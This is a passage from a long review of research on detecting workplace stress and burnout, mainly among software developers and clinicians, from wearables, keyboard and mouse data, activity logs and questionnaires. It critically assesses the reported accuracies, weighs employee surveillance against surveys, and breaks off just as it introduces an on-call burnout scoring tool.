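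If burnout takes months to develop and to lift, it is surprising that 12 nurses, more than a quarter of the group, changed category in 30 days. Some may have been close to the cutoff and moved by a point or two, and others may really have changed quickly. Heart data predicted 13% of the variation in how much exhaustion rose or fell over the month, whereas sleep data predicted none of it. The team suggests that the pulse follows short-term changes and sleep reflects a lasting state. This is reasonable to test, but the team tried many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and describes the study as exploratory.

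The nurses' sleep result seems the most worth following up in developers. Most developers do not rotate between day and night shifts, so irregular sleep might be a better sign of strain in them than in nurses, at least among those who are not on call at night. It could also have other causes, such as a new baby. The clinicians' walking patterns are much less likely to transfer to people who sit at a desk. A study of developers would need to check whether a ring predicts later burnout scores better than the first questionnaire and a simple question about sleep.

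Even a successful study would not settle who should see the result. Ayres and colleagues would like hospitals, as well as individuals, to act on burnout risk, but acknowledge that this could create a culture of surveillance. A ring collects data at night as well as during working hours. European Union law largely prohibits employers from using biometric data to infer emotions at work.

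## Keyboard, mouse and phone data from office workers: laboratory results and field results

Developers use a keyboard and mouse all day, so software can record how they use both without a wearable device. A team at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, has tested whether such recordings reveal stress, first in a simulated office and later at employees' own desks. Two American studies of information workers add data from phones, calendars and webcams. Only one of these studies had a majority of participants in engineering and development, but office work at a computer is closer to a developer's job than nursing is.

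### An insurance company in the laboratory

*The effects of acute work stress and appraisal on psychobiological stress responses* (Kerr, Naegelin and colleagues, 2020) describes what appears to be the experiment behind the first results. Ninety people with an average age of 23 played employees of a fictitious insurance company. They typed up handwritten forms, calculated sales figures and booked appointments between clients and staff. The 85-minute session had six blocks. After each block, participants rated how stressed they felt at that moment, and how pleasant and how activated their mood was.

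The team randomly assigned the participants to three conditions. In two of them, a pair of actors posing as human resources staff announced that in 20 minutes they would interview everybody to find the best candidate for a promotion. When they returned, one questioned people in random order in front of their colleagues while the other took notes. In one of these two conditions, a line manager also kept sending chat messages before the interviews, asking for summaries of the work so far. The control group did the same office work, but a friendly visitor only had them read out a sales dialogue together.

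The interviews increased self-reported stress, heart rate and the stress hormone cortisol. People the manager had interrupted had a larger rise in cortisol than those who only had the interview, yet they found the interview less threatening. A model trained on these self-reports could predict them perfectly and still fail to detect some of people's physical response.

### What the mouse and keyboard features picked up

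In *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection*, Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict three levels of stress, arousal and valence from mouse, keyboard and heart rate variability (HRV) features. Mouse features describe how the pointer travels. For example, if it covers 900 pixels to reach a button 600 pixels away, its path is one and a half times as long as necessary. Keyboard features describe the rhythm of typing, such as the pauses between keystrokes, and how often people make mistakes.

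The best models used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. With mouse and keyboard features, their average F1 was 0.625 for stress, 0.631 for arousal and 0.775 for valence. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three levels were equally common. The scores come from tenfold cross-validation, which tests a model on people it wasn't trained on only if each person's data stay in a single fold.

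To find out which features the models relied on, the team used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features. For example, a model might estimate a 30% chance of high stress on average across participants, but 60% for one of them. With only this person's mouse data, the estimate would be 50%, and with only the typing data, 35%. The mouse data add 20 points if they come first and 25 if they come after the typing data, so SHAP credits them with the average, 22.5 points, and credits typing with the other 7.5. A plot of these values for every prediction shows whether a high value of a feature tends to raise or lower the stress estimate.

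According to ETH Zurich's *Detecting stress in the office from how people type and click*, stressed people moved the pointer more often and less precisely, and covered longer distances on the screen. They also made more typing mistakes and took many brief pauses while typing. Relaxed people moved the mouse more slowly and took shorter routes, and they paused less often but for longer. The team explains this with neuromotor noise theory, which holds that stress disturbs the brain's processing of information and so makes movements less exact. An earlier field study, *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2021), tested a similar hypothesis, that stress is associated with a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

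Some of these differences could come from the work rather than from stress. The interrupted participants had to switch to the chat window, look up what they had done and type a reply, which would take more mouse movement and more bursts of typing even if they were calm. SHAP can't separate the two explanations because it shows only which features the model used. Participants also did no office tasks during the interviews, the most stressful part, so the mouse and keyboard data must come mainly from before and after them.

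Mouse and keyboard features did better than HRV, which surprised the team. They attribute this to the control group also working, so heart rates differed less between the groups than in earlier experiments, where the control group could often relax. Giving the control group work is a strength of the design because employees rarely sit quietly at work. A heart-based model that separates people doing arithmetic under pressure from people sitting quietly may be detecting the arithmetic rather than the stress.

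### Eight weeks at real desks

In 2023 the team was already testing the approach with Swiss employees who had agreed to let an app record them at work. *One does not fit all* (Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 36 office employees. For eight weeks the researchers collected mouse, keyboard and heart data during working hours, along with the employees' own ratings of their stress.

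The researchers built two kinds of model. A general model learns from 35 people and predicts the stress of the remaining one. A personal model learns from only one person's data, recorded before and after whole blocks of time held back for testing. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks all of a person's moments correctly from least to most stressed, and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one. The last column of the table converts this to the share of pairs of moments that a model would put in the right order, assuming normally distributed scores without ties.

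| Model | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.078 | 53% |
| General, with the recent history of each feature | 0.096 | 53% |
| Personal, gradient boosting on mouse and keyboard data | 0.188 | 56% |
| Personal, with the best choice of model and features | 0.296 | 60% |

The general model is close to useless, since random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. The personal models have some predictive value, but the last figure may overstate it. If the team picked the best combination for each person by its result on the test data, part of the improvement is luck. With 100 ratings from one person, the best of ten independent models with no predictive value would reach a correlation of about 0.15 on average.

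A personal model should also do better than guessing the person's usual answer every time. *Toward Robust Stress Prediction in the Age of Wearables* (Booth, Vrzakova and colleagues, 2022) recommends this comparison for any model fitted to individuals. A constant guess can't rank moments, so any correlation reliably above zero means that the sensors add something. But they add little to the accuracy of the estimate. If guessing the usual answer is typically wrong by 1 point, a perfectly calibrated model with a correlation of 0.296 would be wrong by about 0.95 points, and one with a correlation of 0.188 by about 0.98. Few people would install a program that records their typing for such a small improvement. Developers' chat and code data added just as little in the study by Kuutila and colleagues.

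### Why the laboratory result shrank

The laboratory F1 of 0.625 and the field correlation of 0.078 are different measures, so they cannot be compared directly. Still, the laboratory models did clearly better than random guessing among three classes, while the general model in the field barely improved on chance.

The most likely reason is that real work is more varied. Everyone in the laboratory did the same three kinds of task, so a change in someone's typing had few possible causes other than stress. An employee may write a report in the morning, read contracts after lunch and spend the rest of the day correcting a spreadsheet. Typing and clicking differ far more between these tasks than between a calm and a tense hour of the same task. They would differ just as much between a developer writing new code and reading somebody else's. *Lessons From 3 Longitudinal Sensor-Based Human Behavior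 Assessment Field Studies* notes that earlier research on computer use and stress took place in laboratories or in settings with very uniform tasks, such as student exams. Its researchers therefore ran two workplace pilots, with 38 and 19 people.

The stress also differed between the laboratory and the office. In the laboratory, actors with a notepad produce a sharp rise in stress at a known time in nearly everyone. Ordinary stress at a desk is often milder, has no clear beginning, and may come from a sick child or a reorganisation that does not affect how someone moves a mouse. The laboratory volunteers were also unusually alike, because the team had excluded people with acute or chronic illnesses, people on regular medication and heavy users of alcohol or tobacco. D'Mello and Booth (2023), in *Affect Detection From Wearables in the "Real" Wild*, therefore treat daily life as a different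 problem from both the laboratory and studies of people in a restricted set of situations.

The remaining explanation is that people react differently, as the title *One does not fit all* suggests. The personal models' better scores support this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained only on data from the person it was scoring still ordered just 56% to 60% of the pairs correctly.

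### Tesserae: a year of sensors

Tesserae, a project funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, was much larger than the 36-person study. It included 757 knowledge workers across the United States, according to *Jointly Predicting Job Performance, Personality, Cognitive Ability, Affect, and Well-Being* (2020). Booth and colleagues had access to data from 606 of them, including employees of a technology services firm, an engineering company and a small software firm. They analysed the 597 who had answered at least seven stress surveys.

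The participants wore a Garmin wristband for a year, starting in 2018. An app on their phones logged calls, screen time, unlocking and location. Small Bluetooth transmitters at home, on the desk and on a key ring showed when they were at work and when they were near other participants. For the first 56 days, they rated their current stress once a day in response to a text message, from 1 ("no stress at all") to 5 ("a great deal"). They gave 28,226 ratings, fewer than 5% of which were above 3.

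The team turned the recordings into 488 features, about half of them from the wristband, and tested every model on people left out of its training data. They calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings for each person, then averaged the results. A random forest reached 0.19. When the team shuffled each person's ratings among that person's own days before training, the correlation fell to 0.05, so the recordings did contain some information about the ratings.

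It was also better than the measures a wristband gives its owner. Garmin's own stress score had an average correlation of 0.00 with the stress people reported, and HRV had one of 0.01. The wristband's stress score therefore can't replace asking people how stressed they feel, though it may still pick up physical strain that they don't experience as stress.

The most important feature by a wide margin was whether the person had gone to work that day. Others near the top were humidity, sunrise and sunset times, and how much longer people slept at weekends. Booth and colleagues point to earlier research linking weather and sleep to stress. Sunrise and sunset times also shift steadily through the year, so the model may have used them partly as a proxy for the date, which would capture any gradual change in the ratings. It would help to know how accurate a rule with no sensors ("more stressed on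 working days") would be, since employers can usually tell which office workers are at work.

Adding a short anxiety questionnaire, which participants had filled in once at enrolment, raised the correlation from the 0.19 achieved with 488 features to 0.25, an increase of about a third. A person's anxiety score is the same every day, so it can't rank that person's days by itself. It must have made the other signals more informative, perhaps because a short night's sleep affects anxious people more.

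Measured by average percentage error, however, the random forest was no better than models trained on shuffled ratings. Its predictions stayed close to the middle, and it hardly ever identified the rare days rated 4 or 5, which an early warning system would need to detect.

### How a weak result can look strong

A correlation of 0.19 sounds much worse than the accuracies of 80% or 90% in other papers on stress detection. Booth and colleagues think the difference comes largely from how researchers prepare the data. Many sort the ratings into two groups, drop the days with mid-range ratings, or let the same people appear in both training and test data, and each of these makes the task easier. In studies that keep the full rating scale, the links between sensor signals and reported stress tend to be weak.

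Booth and colleagues' own data illustrate this. Solely for comparison with other papers, they split each person's ratings at the median into "low" and "high" and trained a classifier. Its F1 was 0.75, close to the 0.77 of a well-known earlier study. But its accuracy of 0.62, precision of 0.65 and recall of 0.89 imply that about 65% of the ratings counted as high, presumably because many were equal to the median. A program that always answered "high" would then have an F1 of about 0.78 and an accuracy of about 0.65, both better than the classifier's. Booth and colleagues base their conclusions on the correlation instead, and describe the prediction of daily stress from passive sensing as "still largely unsolved".

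### Microsoft's remote workers

The study whose participants were closest to software developers comes from Microsoft's research division. *Advancing the Understanding and Measurement of Workplace Stress in Remote Information Workers* (Morshed, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) followed 46 people at a large technology company for four weeks. About 60% of them worked in engineering and development. Software on their computers counted emails, meetings, keystrokes and mouse clicks and logged which applications they used. It also analysed one webcam image per second to detect 12 facial movements, such as raising the cheeks or lowering the brows, and estimated pulse and breathing from tiny changes in the colour and position of the face.

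About once an hour, participants rated their stress over the previous 30 minutes on a five-point scale, and at the end of each day they rated the whole day. The researchers split each person's ratings as evenly as possible into low and high, and trained a random forest to tell them apart. The table shows how well it performed using one data source at a time. In this test, reports from the same person could be in both the training and the test data.

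| Source | F1, last 30 minutes | F1, whole day |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep (self-reported) | 72% | 68% |
| Facial movements | 68% | 72% |
| Pulse and breathing from the webcam | 63% | 60% |
| Email | 58% | 60% |
| Applications, keyboard and mouse | 57% | 64% |
| Calendar | 48% | 56% |
| Time and weekday | 46% | 51% |
| Eating and drinking (self-reported) | – | 66% |
| All sources | 78% | 73% |
| Random guessing | 48% | 49% |

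The sleep questions that participants answered each morning predicted momentary stress better than any sensor did. Part of this success may come from how the test was set up, because every report from the same day carried the same answers about bedtime, waking and hours slept. If the ten o'clock report was in the training data and the eleven o'clock report was in the test data, the model could match the two reports by their sleep answers and predict the same stress rating. This can't explain the whole result, because the sleep answers also predicted stress well for whole days, where each day has only one rating.

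Keyboard and mouse data, which the Zurich team had hoped would work, performed much worse than facial data, even when combined with application use. Individual signals were weaker still. Keyboard activity had a correlation of 0.05 with momentary stress, compared with 0.55 for participants' own ratings of the demands on them. Computer activity was more closely related to the pace of the day. On days that people called fast-paced, they had more applications open (0.29) and used the keyboard more (0.27), and on days they said had "too many meetings", their calendars were fuller (0.26). A team that wants to reduce stress could start with these measures of workload, without estimating anyone's feelings.

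Participants were most comfortable sharing keyboard and mouse activity and least comfortable sharing webcam data, which was the most informative passive data. On average, they could have accepted all of the sensors, but they were volunteers who had already allowed the software on their computers and could earn up to $300.

Then the researchers tested the model on people it had not seen, and the F1 for momentary stress fell from 78% to 46%, slightly below random guessing. When they added a participant's own first days to the training data and predicted the days that followed, the score rose steadily, to 68% after 15 working days. Since the two classes were about equally common for each person, repeating someone's usual answer should score poorly here, so the model seems to have learned something about the ups and downs of individuals. (The paper also gives 74% after a fourth week, although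 a four-week study leaves hardly any later days to test on.)

This result is better than the one from Zurich. Under the same assumptions as before, a correlation of 0.296 corresponds to sorting about 60% of moments correctly into high and low. The webcam and the sleep diary may each account for some of the advantage, but a system that claims to work without bothering anyone couldn't use a sleep diary. In both studies, the general model failed for new people, and a company that bought such a system would be using it on staff who were new to the model.

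### Who would train a personal model?

Researchers usually conclude that stress detectors should be tailored to each person. *Measuring affective state* found that models trained on a participant's own data significantly outperformed general ones, with average correlations of 0.28 for valence and 0.36 for arousal. In *Generalizable Machine Learning for Stress Monitoring from Wearable Devices*, Vos, Trinh and colleagues (2022) also call person-specific models promising. But a personal model needs weeks of data, and most of the public datasets they reviewed contain less than 24 hours of recordings.

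Training also requires weeks of answers from each person, as calibrating a wristband would. Morshed and colleagues' participants gave about five momentary ratings per working day, so 15 days of training means nearly 80 interruptions per person, a burden the researchers mention. At one rating per working day, the same number of answers would cover almost four months, without software monitoring anyone's typing.

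To be useful, a personal model would have to keep working for months after the developer stops answering questions. None of these studies tested that; the Zurich field study lasted eight weeks and Microsoft's lasted four. Over a year, a developer might switch projects or get a different mouse, which would alter the signals. A developer who starts using a coding agent may type instructions in English instead of code. Each of these changes could require a new round of questions.

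The people who most need a warning are also likely to supply the fewest usable labels. In Tesserae, participants who completed more surveys reported less stress. The association was small, but it suggests that stressed people skip the questions, and Booth and colleagues propose treating missing answers as a signal. Morshed and colleagues had to exclude three people whose ratings hardly varied. A personal model can't learn from someone who always gives the same rating, whether that person is calm, has stopped paying attention or doesn't want to admit to stress. Such a system can therefore best monitor employees who already notice their stress and are willing to report it several times a day.

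Burnout poses a further difficulty because, as with BurnRiSc, if a person is exhausted at the start, exhaustion will become the model's baseline for that person. All these studies used ratings of current or daily stress as labels, and none checked whether the predictions were related to burnout scores months later.

Liu and Ning's experiments with skin data suggest that a system could ask fewer questions if it started from a model trained on people who do similar work, which a large software company could probably arrange. Participants in *Measuring affective state* could often tell in advance which data would be informative about them, so a system might ask people this and record only that data. This would reduce surveillance somewhat, but it again relies on people knowing themselves fairly well.

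Who holds the data would also affect the labels. An employee who suspects that a manager will see their answers has a good reason to report feeling fine, and a personal model trained on those answers would learn to predict that response. The Zurich researchers want to help workers notice stress early and "not create a monitoring tool for companies", and they have been working with employees and ethicists on what an acceptable app would look like.

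## Predicting burnout from questionnaires

Many detectors use questionnaire answers as labels, but the answers can also be the input. A company might ask developers about their workload, their manager and their sleep, then have a model estimate who has burnout or is likely to resign. This requires no sensors, and people know what they are revealing. But if the input and the label are both answers from the same person on the same day, a model can score well just because two questions mean nearly the same thing.

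*Prevalence and determinants of Italian physicians' burnout in the "post-COVID-19" era* used depression and anxiety questionnaires, among other information, to predict which doctors would score above a burnout cutoff. Each additional point on the depression questionnaire raised the odds of burnout by 21%, so a five-point difference multiplied them by about 2.6. Age, sex and years in the job made no significant difference. But the depression and burnout questionnaires both include questions about tiredness and lack of energy, so a doctor worn out by work will score higher on both, whether or not they are depressed.

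This overlap makes it hard to interpret the high accuracies in the literature. Atılgan Sarıdoğan, Erkal and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning approach to behavioral signals of burnout*, cite accuracies of 70% to 98% for professions where researchers have questionnaires such as the Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI). To avoid self-reports in their own study, they used days of absence as a stand-in for burnout among 190 employees in accounting and data jobs. All five models did worse than guessing the average number of absences for everyone. The data also contained errors, including a recorded age of minus 51 for the youngest employee. Replacing a questionnaire with a supposedly objective record therefore does not necessarily improve the label.

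### What the technology-worker surveys predict

Many models of mental health in the technology industry use public surveys by Open Sourcing Mental Illness (OSMI), a non-profit that campaigns on the subject. The surveys ask about age, gender, family history, the employer's health benefits, and how comfortable people feel discussing mental health at work. The models usually predict whether someone has sought treatment for a mental health condition.

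Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026), in *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, trained a small neural network on 1,257 of these responses to predict who had sought treatment. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 51% for always answering "sought treatment" (635 people had and 622 had not). The model may help to explain who seeks treatment, but it can't identify who is burning out, because none of its 19 inputs concerns tiredness, mood or workload.

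To explain each of the model's predictions, Sonna and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of a person's answers that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other answers are. If every such set includes gender, changing only the person's gender would reverse the prediction. This was true for 393 people (31%), and the same was true of family history for 627 people, about half. An employer using this model to offer support could treat two people differently because of their gender, even if all their other answers were the same. The researchers point out that some of the difference may reflect real differences in mental health, but that would still be a poor reason to overlook someone.

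Treatment is also an unreliable sign of current illness. In *A Snapshot of the Mental Health of Software Professionals* (2023), 126 of 500 participants screened positive for moderately severe or severe depression, and 68 of them had no recorded mental health disorder. Conversely, someone who recovered years ago still counts as having sought treatment.

Another OSMI question asks people with a mental health condition whether it interferes with their work. People without a condition have nothing to report, so knowing that someone answered reveals a good deal about the outcome the model predicts. Sonna and colleagues left this question out. A model that includes it should be more accurate, but largely because respondents who answer it have already disclosed a condition.

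Accuracy may also fall as attitudes to therapy change. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) simulated changes in how strongly some OSMI answers depend on others and found classifier weaknesses that standard monitoring missed.

The respondents volunteered to complete a survey about mental illness, so they are unlikely to represent the industry. In future, some answers may also be written by AI, and a burnout detector trained on them would learn from invented cases. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) compares real OSMI answers with AI-written ones. In one example, the human respondent had told an employer about OCD and anxiety, while an AI-written answer to the same question described "feeling burnt out and pretty anxious".

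### Burnout and resignation at one large company

Surveys designed around a theory of burnout include more relevant questions. For *A Model for Understanding and Reducing Developer Burnout* (2023), Trinkenreich, Stol and colleagues surveyed 3,281 people in software teams. Those who reported a better organisational culture, more encouragement to learn and a stronger sense of belonging were more satisfied with their work, and more satisfied people reported less burnout.

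Trinkenreich, Santos and Stol (2024), in *Predicting Attrition among Software Professionals*, analysed a much larger survey of 13,343 employees at a global IT company they call SoftTech. Software developers were the largest group, and the rest included testers and managers. The company's human resources (HR) department ran the survey, which included burnout questions adapted from the MBI.

The results are standardised coefficients, so the −0.30 between burnout and intention to stay means that, at the same level of engagement (energy and absorption in the work), someone one standard deviation higher on burnout was on average 0.30 standard deviations lower on intention to stay. The coefficient between engagement and intention to stay was 0.33. Burnout was lower where people shared information freely and treated failure as a chance to learn (−0.33), had opportunities to learn (−0.26) and felt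 supported by their leaders (−0.17).

Studies of this kind usually measure only intentions to leave, as Kuutila, Ralph and colleagues (2025) do in *Staying or Leaving?*, a survey of 224 software professionals. Others rely on participants' memories. In *Relating Voluntary Turnover with Job Characteristics, Satisfaction and Work Exhaustion*, Massoni, Ginani and colleagues (2019) asked 78 Brazilian developers who had already resigned how exhausted they had been. Their average score was 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but it is hard to know whether that is high without a comparison group of people who stayed.

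SoftTech's HR department recorded that 474 respondents, or 3.6%, left voluntarily in the 90 days after the survey. Trinkenreich and colleagues trained several models to identify them from six scores: burnout, engagement, intention to stay, leadership support, culture and opportunities to learn. The table gives the results for leavers.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
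| Nearest neighbours | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Simple baseline | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The random forest's result is hard to believe. In a test group of about 2,670 people, it would find 90 of the 95 leavers with 18 false alarms, using only attitude scores. Logistic regression, given the same scores, would flag about 1,150 people, only 47 of them leavers. Random forests can detect combinations of scores that logistic regression misses, but people also resign because of a job offer or a partner's move, which these scores don't measure.

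A leak between the training and test data would produce this pattern. Because leavers were rare, the team created artificial ones by blending the answers of real leavers. If they did this before setting aside the test group, the training data would contain near-copies of leavers in the test group. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models can match leavers to these near-copies, which logistic regression can't do because it doesn't memorise individuals. According to the paper, the team added artificial leavers only to the training data. That would prevent this leak if they did it after the split, so the cause remains uncertain. The team has published the dataset, so other researchers could check.

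The paper's introduction calls burnout a stronger predictor of actual departures than engagement or intention to stay, but burnout ranks last of the six scores in the random forest, with an importance of 0.143 against 0.201 for engagement. Six equally important scores would each get 0.167, so the differences are small. If the forest was recognising individuals, the ranking means very little.

If the logistic regression results are more realistic, even people's stated intention to stay was a poor predictor of whether they would leave within three months. One possible reason is that the survey was not anonymous, and an employee with an offer from another company has little to gain by telling HR. Trinkenreich and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have given the answers they thought the company wanted, but add that staff were used to such surveys and knew that managers would not see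 individual answers.

### Does generative AI cause burnout?

Feng, Afroz and Sarma used a similar model to study generative AI in *From Gains to Strains* (2025). They recruited mainly through 56 open-source communities and received 442 usable responses, 90% of them from men. The survey covered demands (pressure to use AI, and workload), resources (control over one's work, and time and training to learn AI) and attitudes to AI. It measured burnout with four statements.

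Burnout was higher among people who reported more job demands (0.40) and lower among those with more resources (−0.36) or a more positive view of AI (−0.25). Together, these three factors explained 40% of the variation in burnout. Feng and colleagues conclude that adopting generative AI "heightens burnout by increasing job demands".

Their model doesn't test this directly. They asked how often people used AI but left the answers out of the model, so it doesn't compare heavy users with light users. Workload contributed more to the demands score than pressure to use AI did, and AI pressure's separate contribution narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). The workload statements quoted in the paper, such as "My job requires me to work harder", do not mention AI.

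The model is also partly circular. One workload statement is "I often have to do more work than I can do well", and one of the four burnout items is about whether the workload is manageable. An overworked developer would report too much work on both, even if their company had never bought an AI tool. Another burnout item is about job security, which news about automation could reduce without causing exhaustion.

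Pressure to use AI was higher in large companies and among people who mainly write code, but neither group reported significantly more burnout. This is rough evidence that the pressure does not strongly affect burnout, although large companies also offered more training, which may have offset any effect.

The written comments make the proposed mechanism more plausible. One developer wrote that "the tools are fine, what they've done to leadership expectations is absolutely awful". Others described repairing generated code or reviewing long, careless submissions from colleagues, while some were glad to hand over tedious tasks. AI may well add to burnout when managers raise targets faster than the tools save time. But a single survey can't show which came first. An unchanged workload may feel heavier to an exhausted developer, and Feng and colleagues note that people already close to burnout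 may adopt AI differently. A company that introduces coding agents one team at a time could test the idea by surveying every team before and after the first teams get access.

### What activity logs add to an earlier answer

To predict burnout, researchers need to question the same people more than once. In *Predicting physician burnout using clinical activity logs*, Lou, Liu and colleagues (2022) had 88 trainee physicians complete a burnout survey every month. The physicians also shared logs of all their actions in the electronic patient records, about 26,000 per person per month. Few developers leave such a detailed record of their work in a code repository.

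| Input | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload measures from the logs | 0.595 | 0.355–0.808 |
| Timing measures from the logs | 0.581 | 0.343–0.790 |
| Workload measures and the initial burnout score | 0.829 | 0.607–0.996 |

The logs alone, which covered ten million actions, predicted burnout barely better than guessing, and the intervals are wide enough to include no predictive value. Adding the burnout questionnaire score from the start of the study raised the AUC to 0.829, but that was not meaningfully better than using the initial score alone.

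Lou and colleagues' improvement came from the earlier burnout score, but later papers describe it less precisely. Atılgan Sarıdoğan and colleagues attribute it to "prior burnout scores or personal traits", and *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* attributes it to "demographic correction". A company that believed these later accounts might combine its activity logs with employees' ages and job titles and expect an AUC of 0.83 without an earlier burnout score.

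An earlier score predicts well because burnout tends to persist, but this also limits its value as a warning. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have burnout in January, and by June five of them have recovered and five others have developed it. A prediction that nobody changes would be right for 90 of the 100 and would identify 15 of the 20 who have burnout in June. But it would miss all five new cases, which are the ones an early warning is supposed to find. A better test would measure how well a model predicts changes, or how well it predicts burnout among people who didn't have it at the start.

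Logs may be more useful for assessing groups than individuals. A second study, *Predicting Primary Care Physician Burnout From Electronic Health Record Use Measures* (2024), linked workload and record-use data from 233 physicians in 60 clinics to two years of well-being surveys. According to Consultant360's *EHR Data Fails to Predict Physician Burnout, May Flag High-Risk Clinics*, the logs were of limited value for predicting which physicians were at risk but might help identify clinics where burnout is more common. The equivalent for a software company would be to look for overloaded teams rather than burned-out developers.

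### Ranking people instead of classifying them

Dei Rossi, Marzorati and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the ladder*, tried to improve passive prediction by changing the task. They gave smartwatches to 239 office and production workers in Italy and Switzerland for nine months. Each month, an app asked them to complete the SMBM, a burnout questionnaire focused on fatigue. The researchers tested every model on people it had not been trained on.

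Ordinary classifiers reached an AUC of 0.66 for physical fatigue and 0.67 for cognitive weariness, and no model did reliably better than chance for emotional exhaustion. The team then trained a neural network to decide which of two people had the higher burnout score, which avoids choosing a cutoff. The network gives each person a number, *f*, from their sleep, pulse and activity over the previous month and some background facts such as age and shift work. If A has the higher questionnaire score, the training penalty for the pair is:

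$$L = \max(0,\; 0.5 - (f_A - f_B))$$

If *f* is 2.0 for A and 1.8 for B, the order is right but the gap is too small, so the penalty is 0.3. If *f* rises to 2.6 for A and stays at 1.8 for B, there is no penalty. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over many pairs. The researchers used only pairs whose questionnaire scores differed by at least half a point, since smaller differences may mean little.

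The resulting rank correlations were 0.29 for physical fatigue and 0.25 for cognitive weariness. If scores are normally distributed, these are equivalent to putting about 60% and 58% of pairs in the right order. An ordinary regression model did slightly better on cognitive weariness, at 0.28. The paper also reports a ranking-quality score of 0.93 out of 1 for physical fatigue, only slightly above the 0.89 for a random ranking.

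The team withheld earlier burnout answers from the models to test whether a system could work without asking workers any questions. But last month's questionnaire would probably predict this month's much better than the watch data did. Between 65% and 71% of the variation in burnout scores was between people rather than within the same person over time, so the correlation between two answers from one worker should be roughly 0.65 to 0.71, more than twice what the ranking model achieved.

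However, the workers often didn't answer the questionnaires. After the researchers removed people with very little data, they had 579 valid questionnaires, 28% of the number expected. Only 129 people provided enough questionnaire and watch data for the final analysis.

### Should companies ask or monitor?

A short, regular questionnaire is clearly the better tool for people who answer honestly. It lets them report burnout directly, costs little, and doesn't record their sleep or typing. Its serious weakness is that the people in most trouble may not answer, or may not tell the truth.

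In work reported by TechTarget, researchers say that many clinicians skip burnout surveys because they are too busy or uncomfortable revealing the answer. *Electronic Health Record Use Patterns Among Well-Being Survey Responders and Nonresponders* offers some evidence against the first reason. It compared 71 physicians in a year when they answered a survey and a year when they did not. In the year they did not answer, they had fewer appointments (a median of 97, compared with 138) and received fewer messages. But a lighter schedule doesn't rule out burnout, because some of these physicians may have cut their hours due to exhaustion or been on leave.

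Non-response can make a questionnaire miss many people with burnout. As a rough example, suppose a company has 200 developers and 120 answer, 24 of whom have burnout. Suppose also that burnout is twice as common among the 80 who don't answer, so another 32 have it. The questionnaire then finds 24 of the 56 people with burnout. The table compares this result with those of two passive detectors that cover all 200 developers and wrongly flag 20% of the healthy ones, assuming normally distributed scores.

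| Method | People with burnout found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, honest answers | 24 | 0 |
| Questionnaire, a third of the 24 hide their burnout | 16 | 0 |
| Detector with an AUC of 0.60, like the physicians' logs | 18 | 29 |
| Detector with an AUC of 0.67, like the best smartwatch result | 23 | 29 |

The questionnaire has no false alarms here only because it also defines who has burnout. It finds about as many people as the better detector, even though it misses everyone who doesn't answer it. Dishonest answers could remove the questionnaire's advantage and would also make any passive detector trained on them less accurate.

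Confidentiality therefore matters more than the choice of questionnaire. People also need a reason to think answering will help. One SoftTech employee who later left wrote that the team had "reported burnout all year and was encouraged to give extra effort". Someone with that experience might reasonably ignore the next survey.

Full anonymity solves part of the problem but prevents individual follow-up. In *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout*, researchers could not link physicians' answers to their activity logs because the survey was anonymous. For the same reason, an anonymous survey can't provide individual labels for a detector or show a developer that their score has risen since spring. An outside service could store answers under a code that the employer can't trace, or developers could complete the questionnaire in an app that keeps the results on their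 own device, but neither option would reach people who have stopped answering.

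## On-Call Health: a tool that scores engineers who answer night-time alerts

Online services run all night, so software companies have their engineers take turns being on call to repair them, often for a week at a time. When a database stops responding at three in the morning, a paging program rings the phone of the engineer on call, who either fixes the fault or wakes a colleague who can (engineers call this escalating). Many on-call engineers are site reliability engineers, whose main job is to keep systems running, but developers often take turns too. The paging program logs every alert, so a company can look up how often alerts woke an engineer without having to ask.

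Between 19% and 23% of workers in the United States, Europe and Australia do some on-call work, according to *How should we manage fatigue in on-call workers?* (Bumpstead, Kovac and colleagues, 2025). Being on call overnight tends to interrupt and shorten sleep, and people can sleep badly even when nobody calls. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners' Sleep* attributes this to uncertainty about whether a call will come and what it will involve, and to worry about missing it. One commenter on the Product Hunt launch page for *On-Call Health* remembered skipping prescribed sleeping pills "just in case", although the incidents "weren't even that bad".

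Little of this research concerns software engineers. *Always available?*, a 2026 review of research on being reachable outside working hours, reports consistent evidence that such availability harms recovery, but nearly all the studies sampled general office staff, people in education or mixed panels. Security staff who respond to cyberattacks are probably the group most similar to on-call engineers. Mehjabin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nepal and others that linked burnout in this group to job demands and poor sleep, and identified the unpredictable timing of incidents as a leading source of stress. Kuutila and colleagues cite a study of developers in which a single night of sleep deprivation lowered the quality of their software.

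Whether more on-call work means more strain is less clear. Ziebertz and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of On-Call Work with Fatigue*, studied 157 Dutch on-call workers and found no systematic relationship between the amount of on-call duty and outcomes such as fatigue. People who cope badly may already have left the rota, which would hide a real effect. Still, the result weakens the case for any tool that estimates strain by counting alerts.

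### The Burnout Detector and its formula

Rootly sells software for paging engineers and managing incidents. In June 2025 its research group released a free program that gives each on-call engineer a burnout score from 0 to 10 (Rootly AI Labs, *Rootly Burnout Detector*, 2025). The score covers the last 30 days by default.

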